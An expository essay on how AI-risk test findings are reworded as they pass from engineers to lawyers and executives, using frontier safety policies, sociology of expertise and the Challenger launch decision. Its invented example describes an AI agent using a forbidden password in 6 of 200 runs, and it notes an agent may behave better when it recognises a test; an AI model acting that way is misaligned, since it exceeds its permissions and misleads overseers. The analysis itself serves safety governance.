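# How safety-critical knowledge passes between engineers, lawyers and executives inside AI developers

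## What engineers, lawyers and executives each need to know about a model's risk

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The engineers and researchers who run those tests rarely decide what happens next. Executives decide whether to release, restrict or delay the model, and lawyers advise on what the company must disclose and influence what it writes down. A risk signal is evidence that a system may cause serious harm, such as a test result, an alert or an expert's observation. It is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it, a step called escalation. Along the way, somebody usually has to restate it for a reader with different training, and this translation can change its meaning.

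The difficulty of passing on safety-critical knowledge is older than AI. Engineers warned of trouble before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost, and people at General Motors had evidence about a fatal ignition switch years before the company recalled it. AI developers have added written statements of intent. Since 2023 many of them have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards and decisions particular model capabilities or risks call for. Most frameworks contain thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the company promises a particular response.

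### Three questions about the same evidence

An engineer needs to know what a test measured and how certain the result is. That depends on how many times the test was run, whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether a determined attacker could get more out of it than the testers did. An engineer's honest answer is therefore often a range with a list of conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, staff treat any one-off measurement of a capability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish one, so the company also considers slower evidence, such as experts trying to break the model.

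A lawyer needs to know what duty or liability follows from a finding, which depends mostly on whether the finding fits a defined category. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company's *Preparedness Framework* uses a much higher threshold for "severe harm": thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore meet the first definition but not the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, but colleagues who use the word "severe" in a meeting could still mean very different levels of harm.

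The legal standard of proof is different too. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI undertakes to update its report on a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. No formula turns a confidence interval into reasonable grounds, so someone has to judge whether the engineer's evidence meets that standard, and a lawyer can't do that well without understanding it.

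Executives have to choose between options, usually by a deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. To make that judgment, an executive wants to compare options, such as launching now or launching in three weeks with better monitoring, but the evidence rarely comes in that form. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds or weighing trade-offs.

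The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) express likelihood in words that readers can interpret differently. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, meaning roughly that it pursues goals its developers did not intend across most situations. It calls catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Words may well be the honest choice. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI system, so an exact probability could be false precision. Still, an executive who takes "somewhat likely" to mean 60% might reasonably make a different decision from one who takes it to mean 85%.

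Changing one verb can change what a finding requires. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra, then an upcoming model, "may meet" its Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model "meets" the threshold. To an engineer, the new wording reports greater confidence, but to a lawyer or an executive it is closer to a new requirement, because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. A company can also act on a hedged finding without removing the hedge. OpenAI had already paused work on Astra when the evidence was preliminary, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

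Engineers, lawyers and executives don't need to master each other's jobs to communicate about a model's risk. Sociologists use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a specialty competently without being able to practise it. A lawyer with this ability can learn a lot by asking how many runs a result is based on.

### The route from a test to the board

At OpenAI, a finding starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results, along with anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders. Sociologists would call this group a trading zone, where people with different languages and aims coordinate on a shared task without agreeing on what it means. As OpenAI describes the process, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research.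 A separate Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, it wrote that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, which means the committee hears about the evidence from the executives whose decisions it oversees.

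Anthropic passes safety knowledge to its decision-makers mainly through its risk report, which assesses the risks from its models and how well its safeguards work. It publishes a report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, was the latest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. Under this policy, subject-matter experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers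 already create.

Under this procedure, the board and the trust receive the underlying report and the internal criticism along with the decision. This seems particularly useful because a director who gets only a conclusion cannot tell whether any of the company's experts disagreed with it.

Lawyers have a peripheral role in the developers' safety policies. OpenAI's legal function oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and after a safety incident the company checks whether any law requires it to notify the authorities. In Anthropic's policy, legal considerations appear mainly at publication. The company may redact a risk report to comply with export controls or contracts. It may also withhold material from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the legal right to keep it confidential, though it expects this to be uncommon. Lawyers can give advice at any other point,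 but outsiders will seldom see it because attorney-client privilege protects against disclosure in court of confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

It is hard to judge from outside how closely practice follows these documents, and some are vague on the most important point, who may stop, delay or approve an activity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found it unclear who held these rights. Only Anthropic described in detail a dedicated executive risk officer or a similar role. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, where the route for safety knowledge starts, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August OpenAI also said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, which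 no longer fitted the systems it was building.

Employees at both companies can also bypass the normal route. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets quarterly updates on such reports. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These options help when a rule may have been broken, but an alarming test result need not involve a breach.

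### Six runs in 200: an invented example

In this invented example, engineers give an AI agent 200 office tasks. Each task includes a file containing a password that the agent's instructions forbid it to use. The agent uses the password in 6 of the 200 runs, or 3%.

With so few failures, the true rate is uncertain. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval from small counts, gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. The company expects 10,000 comparable runs a day after launch, which would mean about 300 forbidden actions a day at 3%, or anywhere from about 140 to 640 across the interval. The engineers would add that these figures depend heavily on how closely real use resembles the tests, since real users may leave fewer passwords exposed. If all six failures came from two of the task designs, the runs were not independent and the interval is too narrow. An agent that recognises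 a test may also behave better in it than it would after launch.

A programme manager condenses the test report for the launch team and writes that forbidden actions were "rare". The word is defensible, since 97% of the runs were clean, but it could describe one run in a million as well as one in 33. The summary doesn't mention passwords, the number of runs or the rate, and without the rate nobody can work out the figure of 300 a day.

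The lawyer receives the summary and is asked whether the model has violated the company's safety framework or done anything the company must report. Because everything happened in a test environment with fake passwords, the lawyer writes "no confirmed violation". That answers the question correctly, but to someone who never saw the question, it sounds as if the agent did nothing wrong. The same wording could mean either that investigators looked and found nothing or that nobody looked. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

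The launch slide shows a green box for agent behaviour because the measured rate, 3%, is below the company's pass mark of 5%. But the interval extends above 5%, so the test has not shown that the agent meets the mark. The box doesn't show an executive the rate, the uncertainty or the daily total, or who chose 5% and why. Another 800 runs might have settled the matter, because the interval would shrink to about 2% to 4% if the rate held at 3%. Executives could reasonably ask whether a clearer result is worth a few days' delay, but they wouldn't think to ask if they saw only a green box.

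No one in this example lied. An executive could check the slide against the memo and the memo against the summary and find that they all agree, because all three come from the same test, some less directly than others. A live demonstration wouldn't help much either, since someone who watched 20 runs would have a 54% chance of seeing no forbidden action.

### Four ways a signal fails

The green box is one kind of failure among several. A risk signal can fail to change a decision in four ways:

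1. Nobody sends it. The engineer sees the six failures, assumes another team is already fixing them, and moves on.
2. Someone changes it on the way, as the programme manager did with "rare".
3. It arrives, but the recipient does not understand it. The executive sees the full figures and takes 97% for a good mark, without multiplying by 10,000.
4. The recipient understands it and overrules it. The executive knows to expect about 300 forbidden actions a day and launches anyway, perhaps because a competitor is about to.

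When a signal is overruled, the decision-maker has received the finding but given more weight to something else, so clearer reports or better-trained lawyers would not have changed the outcome. If the decision was a bad one, the remedies are to change incentives and who else has the right to veto such decisions. In the other three cases, the decision-maker never had the finding in usable form, so better communication could plausibly have led to a different decision.

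Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an executive misunderstood a warning or understood it and overruled it, and the people involved have reasons to confuse the two. An executive who overruled a warning may prefer to say that nobody explained it, while an engineer who lost the argument may sincerely believe that nobody understood.

Complaints from AI company staff in late 2026 leave it unclear whether executives failed to understand warnings about risk or would overrule them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, multiple employees of frontier AI companies said they felt executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. If so, warnings reached executives but weren't understood, or perhaps never reached them. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives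 would choose profits over safety, which would mean overruling the warnings.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Both described what their companies do, but neither addressed whether executives understand what the researchers are telling them.

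The article is decent evidence that some staff believe their executives do not grasp the danger, but much weaker evidence of what any particular executive knew. Mills had more than two dozen sources for the article as a whole, some of them outside the two companies, but does not say how many of them complained about executives. The employees are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how senior they are, which findings they had in mind or whether they ever reported those findings to their superiors. People unhappy with their managers are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

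## How specialists work together without sharing a discipline

An executive who cannot follow a researcher's warning is in a common position, since almost everyone in a large organisation depends on people whose work they could not do. Most organisations function anyway, and historians and sociologists of science have spent decades studying how, mainly by watching physicists. Their findings apply fairly well to AI developers, but safety and launch teams do not always want to work together, as most of the physicists did.

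### How physicists and engineers built radar

The idea of a trading zone comes from Peter Galison, a historian of physics. His *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his book *Image and Logic* (1997), borrows from anthropologists who study trade between unlike cultures. Two groups can trade if they agree on a rate of exchange, even if they disagree about what the goods are for. Galison's later essay *Trading with the Enemy* gives the example of a salt shaker swapped for a statuette that one side treats as a religious object and the other as an ornament.

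His main case is the radar laboratory that opened at MIT in late 1940. Radio engineers knew how to build circuits, but microwaves have wavelengths about the size of ordinary electrical components, so energy leaked away and the engineers' usual calculations failed. Physicists could describe microwaves with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. But they had to solve a hard mathematical problem for each awkward junction in the metal pipework, which was impractical for designing equipment during a war.

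The physicist Julian Schwinger borrowed a method from engineers so that they could work with microwave parts without learning field theory. Engineers had long replaced complicated parts, such as loudspeakers, with imaginary circuits of simple components that behaved the same way from the outside. Schwinger's group worked out these "equivalent circuits" for microwave parts, and engineers could then use ordinary algebra on them. The method leaves out everything that happens inside the part, which did no harm because nobody needed it to predict the output. A summary of a safety test works in much the same way, and it's safe only if nobody who relies on it needs what it leaves out.

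Sharing a room helped too. In the laboratory's first room, an electrical engineer sat beside a cosmic-ray physicist, and a man who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared a corner with two physicists. One experimental physicist complained at the time that seminars "seldom go into sufficient detail to mean much" and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". He wanted people from different groups to work side by side. This is one man's opinion, but an AI company that writes a long risk report and a one-page summary faces both problems, since the report may go unread and the summary may leave out too much detail to be useful.

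### From jargon to creole

Galison uses terms from linguistics to describe how these contacts develop. Groups that start to trade share a handful of terms, which he calls a jargon. If they keep trading, the jargon may grow into a pidgin, a simplified language with a small vocabulary and few exceptions. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. The radar pidgin had become a creole after the war, because students could train in microwave electronics without first becoming field theorists or radio engineers. Biochemistry is also a creole in this sense.

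This progress is not guaranteed, and some pidgins between Korean and English disappeared when the Korean War ended. Engineers and lawyers at AI developers probably have a jargon and perhaps the beginnings of a pidgin. Galison reports a conjecture, which he calls speculative, that pidgins last longer when three or more groups use them, because no single group can absorb the language back into its own. If that holds for companies, engineers, lawyers and executives might do better in one meeting than in a chain of memos between pairs.

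Specialists can expose a mistake with very little shared language. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists, physicists who model particles as tiny vibrating strings, both calculated how many curves of a certain kind fit on a certain surface. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Neither group could follow the other's methods, but both could see that the numbers differed. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' answer. Galison calls that single number the smallest imaginable trading zone. In the invented launch described earlier, the executives saw a green box, so they had no number to compare.

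Pidgins can also leave out exceptional cases, which matters for risk. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote one volume on quantum field theory for experimentalists and another for fellow theorists. The experimentalists' volume gave rules for calculating, left out the general proofs and played down the exceptional cases. This was reasonable because theorists already knew where the rules held. Nobody knows this about a new AI model, so an engineer who drops an exceptional case to keep a summary simple may be dropping the whole finding.

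### Four kinds of trading zone

Galison's physicists and engineers worked together to win a war. In 2007 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman pointed out that people also work together because someone forces them to. They sorted trading zones by whether the parties cooperate freely or under coercion, and by whether their cultures stay separate or merge. They restated and extended this scheme in *Trading zones revisited* (2017).

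| | Cultures stay separate | Cultures merge |
|---|---|---|
| **People cooperate freely** | Fractionated: they share a document or a way of talking, and little else | Inter-language: they build a new common language, as in biochemistry |
| **One side coerces the other** | Enforced: one side hands over what the other demands | Subversive: one side's language overwhelms the other's |

The subversive type could arise in a company that requires every safety concern to appear as a line in a launch schedule, because the safety team may come to think in terms of launch schedules. The name comes from the 2007 paper, and *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* gives the definition used here.

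Collins and colleagues illustrate the enforced type with galley slaves, a comparison they admit is brutal. The slaves may not even know that they are moving a ship. They argue that only the person giving the orders has to understand how the work fits together, and the same is true of ordinary contracts for "deliverables". A contractor who installs a seismometer near a gravitational-wave detector does not need to know that the detector exists.

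This arrangement works if the buyer can specify in advance exactly what it needs. Collins's own group at Cardiff University once hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments, expecting the firm to adjust the work as it came to understand the research. The firm delivered what the contract specified and charged extra for anything else. The group eventually employed its own programmer, who became part of the research team. Collins and colleagues concluded that organisations should absorb expertise they cannot fully specify instead of buying it.

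Nobody can fully specify the safety testing of a new AI model, because the most important result may be something nobody thought to ask for. For example, an engineer who has to give the launch team a pass rate by Thursday can do so without ever mentioning that the model behaved strangely in one test run.

A launch review by a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is formally a fractionated trading zone, but it could easily become more like the enforced type as the launch deadline approaches. The specialists then have no time to learn how the others think, so each answers a question that someone else has framed.

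### Why it matters who can fire whom

Executives can fire engineers and in-house lawyers, so an engineer worried about losing a job or promotion has a reason to soften a finding or answer only the question asked. If nobody objects at the end of a launch review, the executive chairing it can't tell whether the specialists are satisfied or think objecting is pointless. The executive also has less reason to learn the engineers' language, because the engineers will answer either way.

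Galison answers the criticism that his model ignores power by arguing that unequal groups can still learn from each other. The physicists controlled the radar programme and had far more prestige than the radio engineers, yet the engineers changed physics. Schwinger applied their habit of looking only at inputs and outputs to his later work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact.

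The physicists developing radar at MIT during the war could not build a working set without the engineers, and that need kept the exchange between them honest. The need is much weaker inside an AI developer, where an executive can launch a model over the safety team's objections and it will probably still work well enough to sell. Safety researchers have some power because they are scarce and can leave for a competitor. Leaving gets the company's attention, but the company also loses the person who understood the problem.

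Warnings can be lost through coercion, but also through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which information stays hidden because of how an organisation is divided, without anyone intending it. This can happen even in a friendly company.

### Talking well about work one cannot do

A 2008 *American Scientist* review of Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* describes contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity. An engineer who can design and run a model test has it. A lawyer who has spent a year in the engineers' meetings may have interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the test but not to run it.

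Collins coined the term to describe his own experience. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since the mid-1990s, and by the end of the decade he was having technical conversations with them although he was not a physicist. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. A disaffected LIGO scientist thought the project did not understand the noise in its instruments well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins argued this case to Barish, telling him that the work on a 40-metre prototype had not taught him all he needed to know. Barish answered with figures, saying that the prototype was already about sensitive enough and the rest was engineering.

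Collins, a sociologist, took a dissenting expert's warning to the person in charge and argued for it on technical grounds. A good in-house lawyer might do the same for an engineer. But interactional expertise does not extend to doing the technical work, and Collins could not have gone into the laboratory and measured the noise himself.

Collins and Evans hold that a person can come to understand a field completely through immersion in its practitioners' conversation alone, and can then make technical judgements as good as theirs. They conjecture that such a person could be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. Reading is not enough, because much of what people learn from conversation never gets written down. This understanding also fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners. AI changes quickly, so a lawyer who learned how testing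 works two years ago and has not sat in a meeting since could still speak fluently about it but be wrong.

### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test the idea with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge from a particular group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. If the judge can't tell which is which, the pretender has mastered the group's language.

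The experiments began in 2004 with colour-blind people and people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while most people without perfect pitch have heard very little about what it is like. If the ability to pass depends on immersion in talk, colour-blind people should pass as having normal sight, and people without perfect pitch should be caught pretending to have it. The results broadly matched this prediction.

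In 2005 the sociologist Collins posed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test, answering technical questions alongside a real one. Most of the physicists who judged the written answers could not tell which were his. The test left out mathematical calculation and laboratory work. Collins was also unusually dedicated and had done about a decade of fieldwork, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of what a busy lawyer will achieve.

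A harder test followed in 2007 with blind players. Collins and Evans doubted their own conjecture and expected to find where it failed, but to their surprise they didn't. They have since said that the conjecture needs changing for some conditions present from birth, because these conditions affect early brain development.

### Does talk without practice give real understanding?

Several philosophers doubt Collins's claim that people can come to understand a field almost entirely through language. Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger argued that understanding depends on having a body that acts in the world. Much of their dispute with Collins concerned Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but fluent in speech. Collins took her as evidence for his claim. Dreyfus and Selinger replied that she still had a body, with a front and a back, and that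 this was what mattered. Collins and Evans now concede that Sacks's account is not reliable evidence for their purpose, because he was writing about something else.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who worked on the early imitation games, presented workplace evidence that people more deeply immersed in practical work understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that this is to be expected, because people who spend more time around the work also hear more talk about it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory difficult to test. A researcher could refute the theory only by showing that people who failed had every chance to learn the language, and could confirm it only by showing that people who passed had learned from language alone. Ribeiro and Francisco Lima later rejected the theory more fully, arguing that the kind of contact people have had with a practice affects what they can judge, even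 in conversation.

*On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique of Collins, raises the more practical objection that the category puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level, which could make it less useful. A company could make the same mistake by treating everyone who uses the right words in a launch review as equally informed.

Most of this dispute matters less to an AI developer than to philosophers. A lawyer does not have to pass as an engineer, and needs much less knowledge to ask a useful question about a result and notice when the answer is evasive. The sceptics do seem right about discovery, though, because an imitation game tests how well people answer questions, while finding the strange behaviour in run 143 requires reading the logs.

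In the "ambassador" model that Collins and colleagues describe, only one or two people need to spend long enough with another group to represent its views to their own colleagues. Gravitational-wave physicists used ambassadors to decide how many possible detections to pass on to astronomers, who would have to point their telescopes at each one. One physicist wrote in 2016 that the astronomers "would prefer we send out more triggers than less". Someone who could accurately describe what a company's directors prefer would settle many arguments about which test results to escalate. A company can also recruit people who learned another trade first, such as a lawyer who used to be an engineer. Collins and colleagues call this referred expertise.

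### One object, several uses

People can also coordinate through a shared object. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for this in 1989, in a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Amateur collectors, professional scientists and administrators all relied on the same specimens, field notes and maps, but used them for different purposes. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same object. Standardised forms are one of the four types Star and Griesemer identified.

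A safety case could be a boundary object for an AI developer. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers might read it for untested assumptions, lawyers for evidence that the company took care, and executives for the conditions attached to a launch. In the invented launch, each profession had its own document, so they had no shared document that could help them notice they had understood different things.

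Specialists can work with the same object without discovering that they interpret it differently. In the early days of MRI scanning, surgeons sometimes saw a lesion in an image where an engineer would have recognised a false mark caused by the way the machine was being used. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to see the problem and develop procedures that corrected it.

Star herself complained in 2010 that many writers applied "boundary object" to anything that different groups interpret differently, which covers nearly everything. She wanted them to pay more attention to how groups organise work around the object, and to how people move between a loose shared version and the detailed versions they use within their own groups. Collins and Evans have made a similar complaint about "lite" uses of both "boundary object" and "trading zone", where the label replaces an explanation.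 The best reply is to use the term more strictly, so that a risk report the engineers never open again after lawyers edit it counts only as a publication.

Isto Huvila, an information scientist who studied archaeological reports, argued in 2011 that making a boundary object, something different groups share and use in their own ways, is always to some degree an exercise of power. For example, whoever designs a launch form with a box for the pass rate but none for doubts influences which doubts reach the people who read it.

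### Why a glossary is not enough

Paul Carlile, a management scholar who studied product development in manufacturing, distinguishes three barriers between groups: different words (syntactic), different meanings (semantic) and conflicting interests (pragmatic). Each calls for a different remedy, and companies tend to choose the easiest one.

Suppose an engineer tells a lawyer that a filter for harmful requests has "95% recall", and the lawyer doesn't know the term. A glossary solves that problem by explaining that recall is the share of harmful requests the filter catches.

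The lawyer now believes that the filter will stop 95% of the harmful requests customers send. The engineer means 95% of the requests in a test set colleagues put together last spring, and expects determined attackers to look for whatever it misses. Both know the definition, so neither has any reason to look it up again. They will discover the difference only if they work through a case together, such as what happens when someone words the same request ten different ways. A glossary could make the difference harder to discover, because people who have agreed on a definition tend to stop asking about it.

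Now suppose they all understand one another. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would take three weeks and block many harmless requests. The head of product would lose sales, and the lawyer would prefer that nobody describe the missed 5% in an email. Someone has to give something up, or someone with authority has to decide, because better wording can't resolve their disagreement. Carlile points out that knowledge is hard to change because people have built their working methods and standing on it.

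People with conflicting interests can still work together. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on disputes over water in Florida's Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had irreconcilable values. They negotiated a limited set of recommendations on managing the water without giving up those values. A safety team and a product team could likewise agree on what result would delay a launch, ideally before the result comes in, without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

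### What field studies have found in technology firms

Most of this theory comes from studies of laboratories and museums. According to talk notes in Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007), someone asked Galison how much researchers had studied the languages that develop between engineers and business people. He answered that there had been "a little work" and that the subject was very important.

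There is more research on this now, much of it about fairness in AI. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies, nine of which had at least 25,000 employees. They interviewed 17 people and ran five workshops, and some people took part in both. The sample included data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers, but nobody working as a lawyer.

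Deng and colleagues found that some participants had taken on "bridging" work, such as explaining abstract ideas to colleagues in other roles and reconciling measures that did not match. Much of this work was invisible to their employers. One machine-learning engineer used spare time to write material to teach teammates about fairness. A company that depends on volunteers for this work will lose it when they get busy or leave.

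Where fairness work lacked money or official support, participants "piggybacked" on things the company already required, such as privacy reviews, or expressed their concerns in numbers that AI developers respect. This got people to listen, but participants worried that it might compromise the work. They had reason to fear what Collins, Evans and Gorman call a subversive trading zone, since a harm that doesn't show up in a privacy review or a performance measure could easily be overlooked.

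Other research cited by Deng and colleagues found that AI teams often treated fairness as a technical matter and left out people with legal or policy expertise. Excluding these experts is a different problem from lawyers misunderstanding engineers, and it is simpler to fix because the first step is to include them.

The closest work on lawyers and engineers is theoretical. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) analyse how the general duties in the EU's AI Act become technical standards and then tests of particular systems. They argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because it forces lawyers, developers and regulators to negotiate what a requirement means in practice, and that settling the meaning too early would stop them learning. That is plausible for regulators with years to learn, but an engineer who finds a worrying result days before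 a launch needs to know what the rule means now.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented in August 2026, treats AI safety itself as a trading zone where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments exchange work and resources. It draws on a sample of safety experiments, co-authorship networks and job advertisements. In the co-authorship networks, individual researchers with mixed credentials link academic and commercial institutions, much as Collins's ambassadors do. The paper argues that the field's ambiguities are productive and not a sign of immaturity. This may be true of research, where people can make progress for years without defining a term precisely, but a vague term is more dangerous in a launch decision.

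No researcher in these studies watched a frontier developer decide whether to launch a model. Experiments, publications and job advertisements can be studied from outside, and Deng and colleagues relied on what people chose to tell them. When they recruited for their second round of workshops, 42 people responded, 19 answered the scheduling email and six took part, which the researchers thought might reflect how sensitive the subject was. Launch reviews are even more sensitive, and a company's lawyers have a particular reason to keep outside researchers out, because an outsider's presence can weaken a claim of attorney-client privilege. The outside assessors who now work inside some AI companies get closer to these decisions, but their job is to judge the risks, not to study how engineers, lawyers and executives talk about them.

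## How warnings were reworded before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA's launch reviews are easier to study than an AI developer's, because two fatal accidents led to public investigations. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each had seven people aboard.

### What the engineers knew about cold

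Each shuttle had two solid-fuel booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Ignition pressure opened the joint slightly, so the rubber had to spring back and close the gap within a fraction of a second. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the side of the rocket.

That nearly happened in January 1985, on a flight that followed exceptional cold in Florida. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) at launch. Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and left soot that Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described as black like coal. He suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber. Soon afterwards, his colleague Arnie Thompson ran a bench test in which he squeezed a ring between two plates and then drew the plates apart (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). At 100°F the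 ring kept contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

Some evidence weighed against a link between cold and O-ring leaks. Gas also got past a ring on a flight in October 1985, when the O-rings were at 75°F, although the soot was grey and covered a much smaller arc. The rings had held in four ground firings at 47°F to 50°F. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of earlier flights but never received them.

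The engineers had softened their position by the time Challenger was ready to fly. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the fault in the seals. But NASA had reviewed the seals in August 1985 and decided to keep flying during a redesign, so the engineers felt they could argue only for a temperature limit. Boisjoly co-wrote this paper and is defending his own conduct in it, but the account fits the recommendation the engineers made.

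### The calls on 27 January 1986

The forecast for the morning of the Challenger launch was 26°F (−3°C). In the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, participants describe two conference calls the evening before between Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters.

In the first call about the Challenger launch, Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy manager for shuttle projects, heard Thiokol recommend a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard "some questions and issues". Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager one level up. Reinartz testified that he decided not to.

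The second call began at 8:45 pm and involved 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly explained that sealing the joint with cold rubber would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

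George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the second ring should seal even if the first was slow, and that a ring had sealed at 30°F in two tests, though not in a real joint. NASA had flown 24 times under launch rules that set no limit for joint temperature. Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and Mulloy said it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

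### How the burden of proof shifted

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, but the Thiokol discussion lasted about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching.

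Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to show that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Two worrying flights and an alarming bench test are enough to stop a launch if the contractor has to prove that it is safe, but not if the engineers have to prove that it will fail. Leaking joints had survived before, so nobody could have shown that this one was certain to fail. A safety team that has to prove an AI model will cause harm would be in much the same position.

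Participants still disagreed about whether the burden of proof had shifted. Brian Russell of Thiokol compared the call to an ordinary readiness review, Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy said anyone could have spoken. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony is the most convincing evidence of a shift because it reflects poorly on him.

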